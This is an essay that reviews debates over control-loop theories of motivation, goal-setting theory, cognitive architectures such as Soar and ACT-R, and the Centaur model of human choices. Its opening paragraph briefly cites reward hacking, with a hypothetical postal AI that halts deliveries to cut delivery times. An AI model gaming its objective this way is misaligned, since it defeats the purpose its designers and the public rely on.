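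*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) attributes reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in ways its designers never intended, to simulated agents' lack of motives of their own. It argues that only living things generate such motives, out of the physical processes that keep them alive. If so, replacing a simulated agent's rewards with simulated set points wouldn't help. For example, a postal AI that stops the post to reduce delivery times has hacked a set point.

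Slime Mold Time Mold concede that governors don't make a creature harmless, citing Hitler as an example. Byrnes expects powerful AI to have innate drives of some kind. He thinks its safety will depend on which drives its builders choose, and the control-loop model doesn't determine that choice.

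## The case that these models rename what they should explain

The control-loop model also leaves open which drives people have, how they recognise that they have satisfied one, and how they work out what to do when they haven't. Critics think this leaves the model with almost nothing to explain. Their argument goes like this:

1. To explain an action with a control loop, a theorist has to say what the reference value is, how the person perceives the distance from it, and how the person finds actions that reduce the distance.
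2. Engineers know all of this about a thermostat. Nobody knows it about most of what people do.
3. Until someone finds out, the loop rules out almost nothing that a person might do.
4. Once someone has found out, those details explain the behaviour, and calling them a loop adds nothing.
5. The loop therefore renames the problem instead of solving it.

The argument applies to the other general models too. A free energy theorist has to supply the preferences that decide whether an animal looks for food or stays in the dark. Silver and his co-authors at DeepMind would deny that a theorist has to work out the details, since they expect an agent to develop its abilities while it learns to earn reward, as AlphaZero did. That is a good answer for someone building an intelligent system, but someone who wants to understand the system still has to find out what it learned.

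### What it would take to explain looking for a partner

In 2009 a robotics researcher who had based a simulated walking robot on Powers's theory defended the theory in a long online argument. A sceptical reader accepted that one can describe people as control loops, but asked whether this made their behaviour any simpler to describe. Using the example of looking for a partner, the sceptic asked what the reference value is, how sights and sounds become a signal that the person can compare with it, and what the output is. Programmers at the time found it very hard to make a computer recognise an ordinary object, and recognising an attractive person was harder still.

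The researcher replied that the reference value is having a partner, and that people who perceive that they don't have one take whatever steps they think appropriate. The researcher added that anyone who could explain this in more detail, down to the nerve impulses, would know how to build an artificial mind, which nobody yet knew how to do.

The sceptic answered that this only relabels the problem, which seems right for this example. The thermostat's equations give one exact amount of heating for a given setting, gain and weather, whereas the researcher's answer fits joining a dating site, moving to a bigger city, or staying at home to learn the guitar. The phrase about appropriate steps leaves unexplained everything we would want to know about the person's choice. Engineers have since made computers good at recognising objects by training neural networks on huge numbers of pictures, without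 first settling whether perception is part of a control loop.

The researcher objected that no theory yields answers without work. Newton's mechanics has no general formula for the n-body problem, that is, for how several bodies move under one another's gravity. The sceptic replied that Newton's mechanics still lets us calculate any particular case. We start with the positions and speeds of the bodies, add up the forces on each one, divide by its mass to get its acceleration, move everything forward by a small time step and repeat. The calculation may be long, but Newton's law gives the force at every step. Powers's theory has no comparable rule for how attractive one person will find another.

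It does have such a rule for tracking tasks. The researcher pointed to a program that needs only about three numbers to reproduce how a person tracks a target. The numbers differ between people but hardly change over the years for the same person. The sceptic thought this showed only that a simple loop works in a game that needs only a simple loop. Another reader added that a desktop computer can imitate a thermostat with a few lines of code, but nobody would conclude that the computer is made of thermostats. So the tracking results are evidence that people can control a variable very well, but weak evidence that they do everything else the same way.

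The researcher later admitted that his answer about finding a partner had been flippant, and gave a better one. He argued that whoever first proposed that people think with neurons couldn't have explained courtship either. Scientists had to start with easier problems, such as how cells in a cat's brain respond to what it sees, or how the nerves of a tiny worm connect. He thought research on control loops was at the same early stage, and that tracking tasks were the right place to start.

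According to this defence, the fact that nobody knows the details doesn't make the loop only a name, since people could be made of loops that nobody has traced yet. The sceptic objected that even the first theory of neurons would have needed working parts that explained something. A scientist can also find a neuron under a microscope without knowing what it does, but to find the loop behind courtship, someone first has to guess which variable it controls.

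### Whether it helps to know what to look for

A self-help teacher in the same argument, who used Powers's theory with clients, agreed that describing someone's reference value and how they perceive it solves most of the problem. He said this was why the theory was useful, because people who use it know what to look for. For example, he would ask a client who couldn't get to work on time to imagine not going at all and notice what seemed bad about it. The client might be trying to avoid a scolding or to feel responsible, and these call for different remedies.

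The sceptic said this was like praising Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets move on circles upon circles, on the grounds that astronomers must already know where the planets are to choose the right circles. People also ask one another what they are afraid of without having heard of control theory. The teacher's method may well work, but its success would be evidence for the theory only if the theory had led him to do something common sense would not.

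The teacher argued that Powers's hierarchy explains, as other theories don't, why a smoker who gives up cigarettes may start chewing gum only some time later. Higher loops in the hierarchy average their perceptions over longer periods, so when a person drops a habit, the error in the loop it served builds up slowly. This is more than a new name for the behaviour, because it predicts when a replacement should appear. But another reader found an article arguing that researchers had looked for such replacements and failed to find them. The teacher replied that the article defined a replacement too narrowly, so the two sides still disagreed about whether there was a delay to explain.

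He argued more convincingly that an experimenter can learn something from a loop without understanding every part of it. We can find out that a rat presses a bar to control its supply of food without knowing how the rat recognises the bar. This is a good reply to the claim that a loop rules out almost nothing until someone has worked out all its details. But it only works if the experimenter can disturb the controlled variable, which is easy with food pellets and much harder with someone's hopes of marriage.

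The two defenders also disagreed about courtship. The teacher thought it ludicrous to treat having a partner as a single controlled variable. He suggested that several variables, including how attractive people think they are and how much recent success they have had, together set the lowest standard they would accept in a partner. The sceptic took this disagreement as a sign that the theory itself implied neither answer. The sceptic was right about the framework, but the teacher's version is closer to a specific model. If it is right, people's standards should fall after a run of rejections, which researchers could test.

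In his most detailed example, the teacher broke down a driver's braking into a chain of loops running from the car's speed to the leg muscles. The sceptic welcomed the detail but doubted that it helped, and tried the same method on baking a cake. In ordinary language, the cook opens the oven, puts the tin on the middle shelf, closes the door and sets the timer. In the language of loops, the cook raises the door's openness from 0 to 1, reduces the tin's distance from the shelf to 0, returns the openness to 0, and then corrects the error in how appropriate the timer's setting is, a variable that is just another name for knowing how long a cake takes.

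The teacher replied that the cook's list describes only a day when everything goes to plan. The cook skips setting the timer if a helper has already set it, and walks round any milk spilled on the floor. A machine that followed the list would do neither. To predict what the cook will do, we need to know what each step is for and how the cook can tell that it is finished.

This is his best answer to the claim that a loop adds nothing once someone has supplied the details. The same skills lead to different behaviour when something goes wrong, depending on whether they are arranged as a fixed list or as a set of loops. But Miller, Galanter and Pribram's cycle of testing and operating has the same advantage, and almost any account in which actions have goals would too. This difference in behaviour is a reason to include feedback in a theory of baking, but it doesn't show that feedback explains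 how the cook knows about cakes.

The sceptic's more general worry was that one can restate any behaviour as a network of loops, just as one can restate it as a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A therapist could tell unhappy people that they have 1s where they need 0s, and that they should erase the 1s. But to know what each 1 stands for in a person's life, the therapist would already have to understand the person, and the advice would come from that understanding.

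Several years later another admirer of Powers's theory conceded much of this. He wrote that enough loops can compute anything, so knowing that minds run on loops narrows down what they might do about as much as knowing which language a program is written in. He still thought the theory useful because it describes how the mind's program divides into parts, which helps in finding faults, but he had no example of a problem that this approach had solved and others couldn't. By then the self-help teacher no longer felt that the theory explained everything, though he still believed it was true.

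### The dispute over motivation at work

Psychologists who study motivation at work had already published a similar dispute. In *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, Locke (1991) criticised attempts to explain people's efforts at work with control loops. He had spent 25 years developing the rival goal-setting theory, which holds that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy goals, vague goals or none. He estimated that the research behind it covered about 500 studies, 40,000 people and 88 tasks.

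Control theorists had matched each part of a heating system with something human. They treated the thermostat's setting as a goal, the thermometer as the senses, and the comparator as judgement. One of them, Michael Hyland, matched a machine's sensitivity to error with a person's commitment to a goal. Locke called this "cross-labeling" and objected that using the same words for two things doesn't make them the same. He argued that commitment is a state a person experiences, while a machine's sensitivity is not.

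A control theorist could answer that two systems can work alike even if only one of them has experiences. Locke's stronger objection was that people don't respond to errors the way a heating system does. Someone who misses a target at work may try harder, change methods, ask for help, deny having missed it, lose interest or leave. To predict which, we need to know whether the person noticed the shortfall, how they judged it and what they decided to do. The loop diagram has a place for each of these but doesn't explain them.

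Howard Klein of Ohio State University had tried to fill this gap in 1989 with an expanded control theory that listed 33 hypotheses, some with more than one part. Counting the parts as well, Locke traced 15 to goal-setting theory and 8 to expectancy theory, which explains effort by how likely people think success is and how much they would value it. He traced another 3 to research on how people explain their successes and failures, 2 to research on job satisfaction, and one or two each to two other theories. Some of the rest, such as the claim that people have hierarchies of goals, seemed obvious to him. He agreed with the borrowed hypotheses because they rested on data, but asked what control theory had contributed.

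Locke's example was feedback. Klein wrote that control theory elegantly explains why goals and feedback work best together, because people adjust their effort when they know how their performance compares with a goal. Locke replied that this leaves out how the knowledge changes the effort. Suppose a student learns that she scored 126 points in an exam. The number means little to her until she knows it is a B and that she needs an A to keep her scholarship. What she does next depends on how she judges the result and whether she thinks she can improve.

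Other control theorists had added their own ideas. Carver and Scheier proposed in 1990 that people monitor both how large an error is and how fast it is shrinking. They feel good if it is shrinking faster than they want, bad if it is shrinking more slowly, and neither if the speed is just right. Slime Mold Time Mold similarly holds that large, fast corrections bring the most happiness.

Carver and Scheier predicted that people feel neutral when they progress at the speed they want. Locke thought research had already shown this to be wrong. He wrote that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with the goal, and that someone who just meets a goal is at least slightly pleased. But meeting a goal isn't the same as progressing at the wanted speed. A better test would be to study someone who is improving quickly but knows that she will miss her deadline. On Carver and Scheier's theory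 she could feel good, while Locke would expect her to be disappointed. This would not settle the matter if she wants to progress at the speed the deadline requires, because then both theories predict disappointment. A researcher would therefore have to find out what speed she wants before asking how she feels.

So, in Locke's view, control theorists had nothing of their own if they borrowed from other theories, and no evidence if they reasoned from the loop. His own theory has gaps in much the same places. In it, people pursue a goal with skills they already have or, when those fail, with new plans they make through conscious problem solving. The theory doesn't explain how they solve the problem, just as control theory doesn't explain how a lonely person chooses the appropriate steps. It is informative anyway, because it predicts that a specific, difficult goal will improve performance, which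 could have turned out to be false. A theory can therefore be informative without explaining its hardest parts, as long as it predicts something.

### Creating errors as well as reducing them

Locke also argued that control theory leaves out half of motivation. If people mainly wanted to get rid of errors, they would lower their goals to match what they had already done, or have no goals at all. Instead they create errors by setting goals beyond what they have done. A runner who has covered 10 kilometres in 55 minutes could make 55 minutes her goal. She is more likely to aim for 50, which creates an error of five minutes, and then train for months to remove it. When she succeeds, she may aim for 48. The psychologist Albert Bandura described motivation as a cycle in which people first upset the balance by setting a challenge and then restore it.

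The reference value r is fixed in the thermostat's equations, so they can't explain why the runner changes her target. Powers's hierarchy can partly explain it. Higher loops change the targets of lower ones, as they did when the waiter raised his tray, so the runner may set a harder target because a higher loop has its own error, perhaps in how fit she feels. Locke replied that this only moves the question up a level. If reducing errors is all that motivates people, he asked, why would they have a hierarchy of goals at all?

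Klein (1991), in *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, answered that control starts with choosing a goal, since there must be a standard before anything can be compared with it. He agreed that the original mechanical theory doesn't describe people adequately, but thought it unfair to judge a theory by its origins. His version kept the feedback loop, which he thought was the part that mattered, and added the judgements and expectations that a thermostat lacks.

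He illustrated the hierarchy with a salesperson who wants to sell $100,000 of goods in a quarter but sells only $20,000 in the first month. The remaining $80,000 becomes a goal of $40,000 for each of the next two months, which becomes a goal of contacting 10 new clients a week. The salesperson could remove the error more easily by accepting a total of $60,000 or by resigning. Meeting the original target leads to a bonus that helps pay for a house for the family, though, so lowering it would create an error higher in the hierarchy. But if regular customers start ordering enough, the salesperson can drop the 10 new contacts without giving up anything else.

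This answers the objection that people who dislike errors would lower their goals. It also predicts that people will abandon a goal more readily when they find another way to reach the goal above it. Klein conceded that the hierarchy ends in general principles, such as moral ones, whose origin control theory may not explain, but he added that other theories of work motivation don't explain it either. That is a fair defence against Locke, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of whether anyone has explained where reference values come from.

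Klein also doubted that people create errors as eagerly as Locke and Bandura supposed. They often reach a goal, decide that the result is good enough and turn to something else. If people naturally set themselves difficult goals, researchers wouldn't have needed to assign such goals to improve performance. He thought control theory better suited to ordinary behaviour because it allows that people may raise their goals, keep them or give up. But to predict which of these someone will do, his model relies on how valuable and achievable the goal seems, which are ideas from expectancy theory.

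As for borrowing, Klein said that more than half of his hypotheses came at least partly from thinking in terms of control, and that no other single theory could account for all of them. The loop showed how separate theories fitted together. For example, expectancies affect which goal a person chooses, while explanations of failure affect what they do after noticing an error. In effect, he argued that a loop adds something even when its contents come from elsewhere, because how they are arranged also matters.

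He accepted that, with hindsight, one could derive his hypotheses from the older theories. But nobody had done so, and almost all the research on how people divide their effort among competing goals had come from control theorists. This suggests that the loop is good at prompting questions, but it doesn't show that people's minds contain the loop, since a misleading comparison can also prompt good questions. Klein wrote that the evidence for the theory's distinctive claims was only beginning to appear, and that the theory should be judged by it.

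The dispute resumed in 2003, when Bandura and Locke criticised the work of Jeffrey Vancouver, who had used control theory to predict that confidence can harm performance. According to *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver replied with a long review of control theory, *The depth of history and explanation as benefit and bane* (2005). He argued there that the dispute came from misunderstanding the history of control theories and the different levels at which one can explain the same thing. On this view, "she worked harder because she cared about the goal" and "the loop had a high gain" could both be true, with the second describing how the first comes about.

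Explanations at different levels don't have to compete, as Marr's cash register illustrates. But new vocabulary alone doesn't take an explanation to a deeper level. If a psychologist infers a high gain only from how hard someone works, "high gain" is another name for working hard. The gain starts to explain something when the psychologist measures it in one task and uses it to predict how the person will react to a setback in another.

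### Whether the brain needs a single theory

Klein saw one loop's ability to bring many theories together as an advantage, but Byrnes questions whether that is worth wanting. He accepts that the brain contains some loops, so his comparison of the brain with a body of shoulders and kidneys doesn't depend on loops being empty. He thinks each loop has to be discovered separately, and knowing how the brain controls hunger may not help much to explain how it understands a sentence.

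Biology does have general theories of the body. Shoulders and kidneys are both made of cells, and natural selection shaped both. Biologists rely on these facts constantly, but nobody could work out from them that a kidney filters blood. A defender of control loops could accept this comparison and claim that many parts of the mind share the loop, as parts of the body share cells. That would be a much weaker claim than that the loop explains the mind, and the defender would still have to show that the loop is as common in thinking and remembering as cells are in the body.

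The philosopher Aaron Sloman objected in 2013 that Andy Clark's account of the brain as a predictor of its own input treated all cognition as online control, meaning the moment-to-moment control of an animal's dealings with its surroundings. Sloman argued that this ignored other important parts of intelligence. Someone who lies in bed working out whether a sofa will fit round the bend in the stairs isn't correcting anything they currently sense, and neither is someone who wonders whether there is a largest prime number.

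Powers's account of imagination, in which people replay stored perceptions, is a plausible start at explaining how someone moves the sofa. A person can imagine tilting it, imagine it hitting the wall, and try another angle. The account is less helpful for the proof about prime numbers. We could say that the mathematician wants to perceive a finished proof and acts until she does, but this is the same kind of answer as the one about wanting a partner. It explains when she will stop, but not how she thinks of multiplying all the known primes together and adding one.

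### Motives as black boxes

The psychologists Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach have made a similar complaint about motivation research in general. Psychologists explain a great deal of behaviour by high-level motives, such as a need for competence. Murayama and Jach argue that these motives are black boxes, which researchers treat as causes of behaviour without saying what they are or how they produce it. If we say that a woman reads a lot of history because she is curious, but our only evidence of her curiosity is that she reads so much, we haven't explained why she reads.

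Murayama and Jach want researchers to study the mental computations that lead to such behaviour. The woman may read one surprising fact, notice a gap in what she knows, expect the next chapter to fill it, and find the answer rewarding enough to look for another gap. On this account, curiosity is the name that she and other people give to the resulting pattern, not a single thing that sets the process going.

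Motives can be defended on the grounds that a concept is often useful before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. People measured temperature and used it to make predictions long before they knew that it reflected the motion of molecules. Similarly, if a questionnaire about curiosity predicts who will sign up for evening classes next year, the score carries information and the explanation is no longer circular. It is still incomplete, because it leaves out what would make a person more curious and why someone is curious about history but not chemistry.

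The governors in *The Mind in the Wheel* are partly an attempt to open such boxes. The one for thirst, which senses the concentration of the blood, clearly explains more than saying that people drink because they are thirsty. The governor for social standing is much closer to a black box, because nobody has said how a person computes their standing from a colleague's tone of voice or an invitation that never came. Anyone programming that governor would have to write this missing step before the program could run.

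## The case for detailed, working models of the whole mind

Allen Newell, who had helped to build the General Problem Solver, thought psychologists should write out such missing steps in full, for the whole mind at once. Like supporters of control loops, he wanted a single theory, but one detailed enough to run as a program and perform the tasks that psychologists give to people.

### Newell's complaint

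In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) commented on the papers at a symposium of leading experimental psychologists. He admired them all but doubted that they would ever combine into one account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people process information one item at a time or all at once. To Newell, psychologists seemed to be playing twenty questions with nature without ever getting a final answer to any question.

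One of Newell's examples concerned hearing. If people hear three items in one ear and three different items in the other at the same time, they find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, a new paper attributed it to how long each item has to wait in memory, and Newell was confident that this wouldn't settle the matter either.

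He blamed the confusion on people's freedom to do the same task by different methods. Averaging people's results can hide these differences. Suppose ten people each learn an answer all at once, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on. Their average score rises by 10 percentage points a trial, as if each person had learned gradually.

Newell argued that theorists need to know a person's goal, the task and the fixed machinery of the mind to work out which methods the person could be using. That machinery includes what he called the control structure, which determines which step comes next. The term comes from programming and is unrelated to feedback control. Psychologists left the control structure out of their flow diagrams, so they could always suggest another method to explain an awkward result.

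Newell suggested building programs that perform the experimental task, or studying all of one complex task, such as chess. His most ambitious suggestion was a single program that would carry out the instructions for many different experiments. He developed this idea in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, using a program called Soar as his main example.

### One cycle of a working architecture

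Soar is a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same whatever the task. The other well-known one is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the two have the same broad layout. Perception changes the contents of working memory, which holds what the system is currently dealing with. When those contents meet the conditions of a rule in long-term memory, the rule can start an action. Learning can't change this layout.

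Soar works in a repeating cycle, which *Score* (2023) divides into input, elaboration, decision, application and output. A water-jug puzzle, the case study in *NL2GenSym* (2025), can illustrate this cycle. Suppose Soar has a 5-litre jug, a 3-litre jug and a tap, and must end up with exactly 1 litre in the smaller jug.

At the input phase, working memory records that both jugs are empty. During elaboration, every rule whose conditions hold adds its suggestions, and a rule for filling jugs adds one for each jug. In the decision phase, Soar compares the suggestions using any preferences its rules supply. If those preferences favour filling the small jug, Soar fills it in the application phase and sends any movement commands in the output phase. Three more cycles solve the puzzle. Soar pours the 3 litres into the large jug, refills the small one, and uses it to top up the large one, which takes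 2 litres and leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

If the rules give no preference between the jugs, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal of choosing between them and runs the same cycle on that subgoal, perhaps by simulating each move to see where it leads. Afterwards it stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it can choose immediately next time. According to TECFA's *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a summary of the theory, people learn about one chunk every two seconds on average while solving problems.

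Like Miller, Galanter and Pribram's cycle, Soar acts until it reaches its goal. But Soar replaces the box labelled "operate" in their diagram with a procedure that anyone can run and inspect, including the steps it follows when it can't determine what to do next.

ACT-R makes firmer commitments about time. Normally each rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, and only one can fire at once. A fact is easier to retrieve if the person has used it often and recently. Leaving out the effects of context and random noise, its activation, A, is

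A = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

where each t is the time in seconds since one of the occasions when the person used it. The time it takes to retrieve the fact is then

retrieval time = F × e^(−A)

where F is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose that F is 0.1 seconds. A phone number that someone last used 4 seconds ago, and never before, takes 0.2 seconds to retrieve. After 100 seconds without practice, it takes a full second. A model that fires one rule to look up the number and another to start dialling therefore predicts a delay of 0.3 seconds in the first case and 1.1 in the second, plus the time for seeing and moving.

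A bare control loop makes no such prediction, since it could contain any kind of memory. In ACT-R, the time since each past use of a fact only grows, so waiting alone can't make the fact easier to retrieve. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point to exclusions like this as a strength of architectures. They write that no serious theory of cognition lets people remember long lists of words better than short ones, or strengthens actions that bring no reward.

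An architecture still needs knowledge, so to model the hungry person, someone would have to write rules about fridges, shops and diets, just as someone had to describe each new problem for the General Problem Solver. *NL2GenSym* describes a way for language models to write Soar's rules from ordinary language. That saves the modeller work, but it doesn't explain how the hungry person acquired them.

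### Small theories and adjustable parts

Herbert Simon, Newell's partner on the General Problem Solver, answered at a later symposium that there was a way to win at twenty questions. He preferred small theories of particular tasks. One of these, from his work on chess with William Chase, explained how masters could learn to recognise far more patterns of pieces than beginners. Simon had also helped to write a program that performed the experimental task, so Newell considered the chess work the closest thing to a complete model at his own symposium.

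But Newell pointed out that the theory did not yet explain why masters play better. A natural suggestion was that masters associate each pattern with particular moves. To test this, someone would have to build it into a program and see how well the program played. A small theory can be right about its own task and still not explain what made the task interesting.

Large theories have the opposite problem, because they have so many parts to adjust. If an ACT-R model responds half a second too slowly, the modeller can lower F, remove a rule or assume that the person had been rehearsing the answer. Cooper and Shallice (1995) examined Soar carefully in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* and concluded that it was poorly specified as a psychological theory and did not stand up to testing as a unified one. They also raised the problem of irrelevant specification, which is that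 a program won't run until somebody has settled every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. In the jug puzzle, for instance, Soar might simulate filling the large jug first or the small one. The order affects how long Soar takes, but a success or failure that depends on it isn't evidence for or against the theory.

One way to answer the critics is to measure a model's adjustable parameters separately. Newell described a thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more parameters, including the times for moving numbers in and out of memory. He estimated them from separate small experiments instead of choosing the values that best matched the multiplication times. The multiplication times could therefore have contradicted the model, which is the kind of test the critics wanted.

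Richard Cooper later treated architectures as research programmes in the sense of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Researchers protect a few central assumptions, revise the others when a prediction fails, and judge the programme by whether the revisions lead to new discoveries. This describes work on Soar and ACT-R well, but it makes failure slow to recognise. Dansereau's method is stricter, but it constrains the timings more than the rules, which modellers usually write anew for each task. Newell's program that takes its own instructions would also have removed the freedom to write those rules.

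### A language model trained on ten million choices

Centaur, the newest candidate for a unified model, has no hand-written rules. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote the records of 160 psychological experiments as ordinary text. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical line records that a participant pressed a certain key and won 84 points. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

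To test Centaur, the team held back data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Each model's score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Free energy theorists call −ln p surprise. The team compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 hand-made models from psychology and statistics. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data.

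| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-made model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the hand-made models. It beat them in all but one experiment. In the game with a new story, players looked for treasure on magic carpets instead of in spaceships. With three slot machines, guessing at random would score 1.10, so the hand-made model, fitted to a game with two, was hardly better than guessing. On logical reasoning, the extra training clearly helped, but Centaur typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 19 per cent.

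The comparison puts the hand-made models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, because some people learn faster or take more risks than others. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. Centaur could use a new participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions, so some of its lead may come from tracking differences between people.

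Centaur also played on its own, with its choices fed back to it in place of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did, an average of 54.1 points against their 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In another test, it predicted people's moves in simple economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. People had also predicted other people's moves more accurately than the artificial player's.

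### Whether Centaur behaves like a person

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating their behavior. Suppose someone plays the left of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the right one 45 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulation that starts on the left machine and uses only this rule would never switch to the right one.

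*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in Centaur. One task used two slot machines whose payout rates, 80 and 20 per cent, swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The records came from a simple learning model, not people, so this result shows that Centaur failed to behave like that model. The other two tasks had human data. In one of them, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players must notice that an unstated rule has changed, and Centaur made many more errors than people do.

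Namazova and colleagues' remaining task was the slot-machine game in which Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova's team found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. The two teams measured exploration differently, so both results could be correct, but a model that explored for the same reasons as people should pass both tests.

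Other critics gave Centaur tasks designed to exceed human limits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues object that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and it could respond in a thousandth of a second when prompted to. Centaur can look back at everything in its input, so it doesn't forget earlier digits. An architecture with a realistic working memory would fail at the long list for the same reason that people do.

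It is also unclear whether Centaur uses the task instructions. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions, leaving the record of what each participant saw and did. Centaur still outperformed the hand-made models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed them on two. People tend to repeat or alternate their key presses, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without any information about the task.

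In another version, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. Centaur did not do so, which they took as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. This is their least convincing test, because the record after the order showed a participant plainly ignoring it, and a good model would predict that the participant would keep doing so. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using more than habits. In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach but enough to shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked Centaur's creators for a response but had received none when the article appeared.

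### Whether it explains anything

Orr and colleagues, several of whom work on cognitive architectures, make a more basic objection. Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including patterns that no human mind would produce. They ask what bad predictions would have refuted, since the fault could lie in the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about people. Nobody can extract from Centaur the kind of principle that control-loop theories offer, although it predicts every choice and those theories often lack the details to do so.

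The following year, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argued in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that Centaur performs one task rather than 160. In their view, it reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. They imagine a demon that can identify the exact procedure behind any performance. The demon, they say, would find the same procedure in all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's experiments.

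This argument may also count against Soar, which runs the same decision cycle on every task, with only the contents of its memories changing. Orr and colleagues could reply that Soar's rules, which anyone can read, amount to different methods for different tasks. But Centaur might also contain different methods, spread over its parameters where they are harder to see. The demon's verdict depends on describing Centaur only as a predictor of text, and researchers would have to look inside Centaur to find out whether that description is complete.

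A simpler complaint from the same group is that Binz and colleagues left models built in ACT-R or Soar out of their comparison. Such models might well predict less accurately, since nobody designed them to predict individual key presses from text. The result would still help show how much accuracy one gives up for a mechanism people can follow.

When The New York Times (2025) asked Binz about the objection that science aims at understanding and not prediction, he agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark. An accurate model that people cannot interpret can show how much of human behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much an interpretable theory still fails to predict.

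### Searching for small models

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product good or bad. The original researchers had considered three strategies. A person might count the good ratings, weight them by each expert's reliability, or follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

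The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule fitted better than any of the original strategies. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained a good deal of regularity that the rule did not capture.

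The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, while only the two least reliable experts like B. Counting good ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. The best-expert strategy weights the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. If a person puts 70 per cent of the weight on the best-expert strategy, A scores 1 overall and B about 0.86, so the person prefers A.

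This model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and its rule fits in one sentence. It also changed the psychological conclusion, since the original comparison had favoured weighting experts by their reliability. However, the team scored the rule on the same participants whose choices they had looked at when revising it. The penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct for that, so the rule needs a test on new people. Binz, Rmus and colleagues have since automated the revisions in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025). On a task of this kind, their method found readable models that predicted people's choices about as well as the randomness in those choices allows.

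Other researchers search for small models without a large one to guide them. A standard hand-made model of learning from reward updates the value, V, of an option after each reward, r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

With α at 0.5, a machine's value V rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after a win (r = 1) and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after a loss (r = 0). The formula always moves V the same fraction of the way toward r. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) let the data determine the rule. They trained networks with one to four units, each holding a single number from one trial to the next. With so few numbers, one can plot how each changes after a win or a loss and read the strategy from the curve. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than the hand-made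 models, and about as well as much larger networks.

Researchers can also search for programs directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write short programs that predict choices, kept the best ones and had the model vary them. The best programs outperformed the leading hand-made models for all three species studied. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce people's and animals' mistakes as well as their successes. A network is less likely to match both by accident, because fewer mechanisms produce the same mistakes than produce the right answers.

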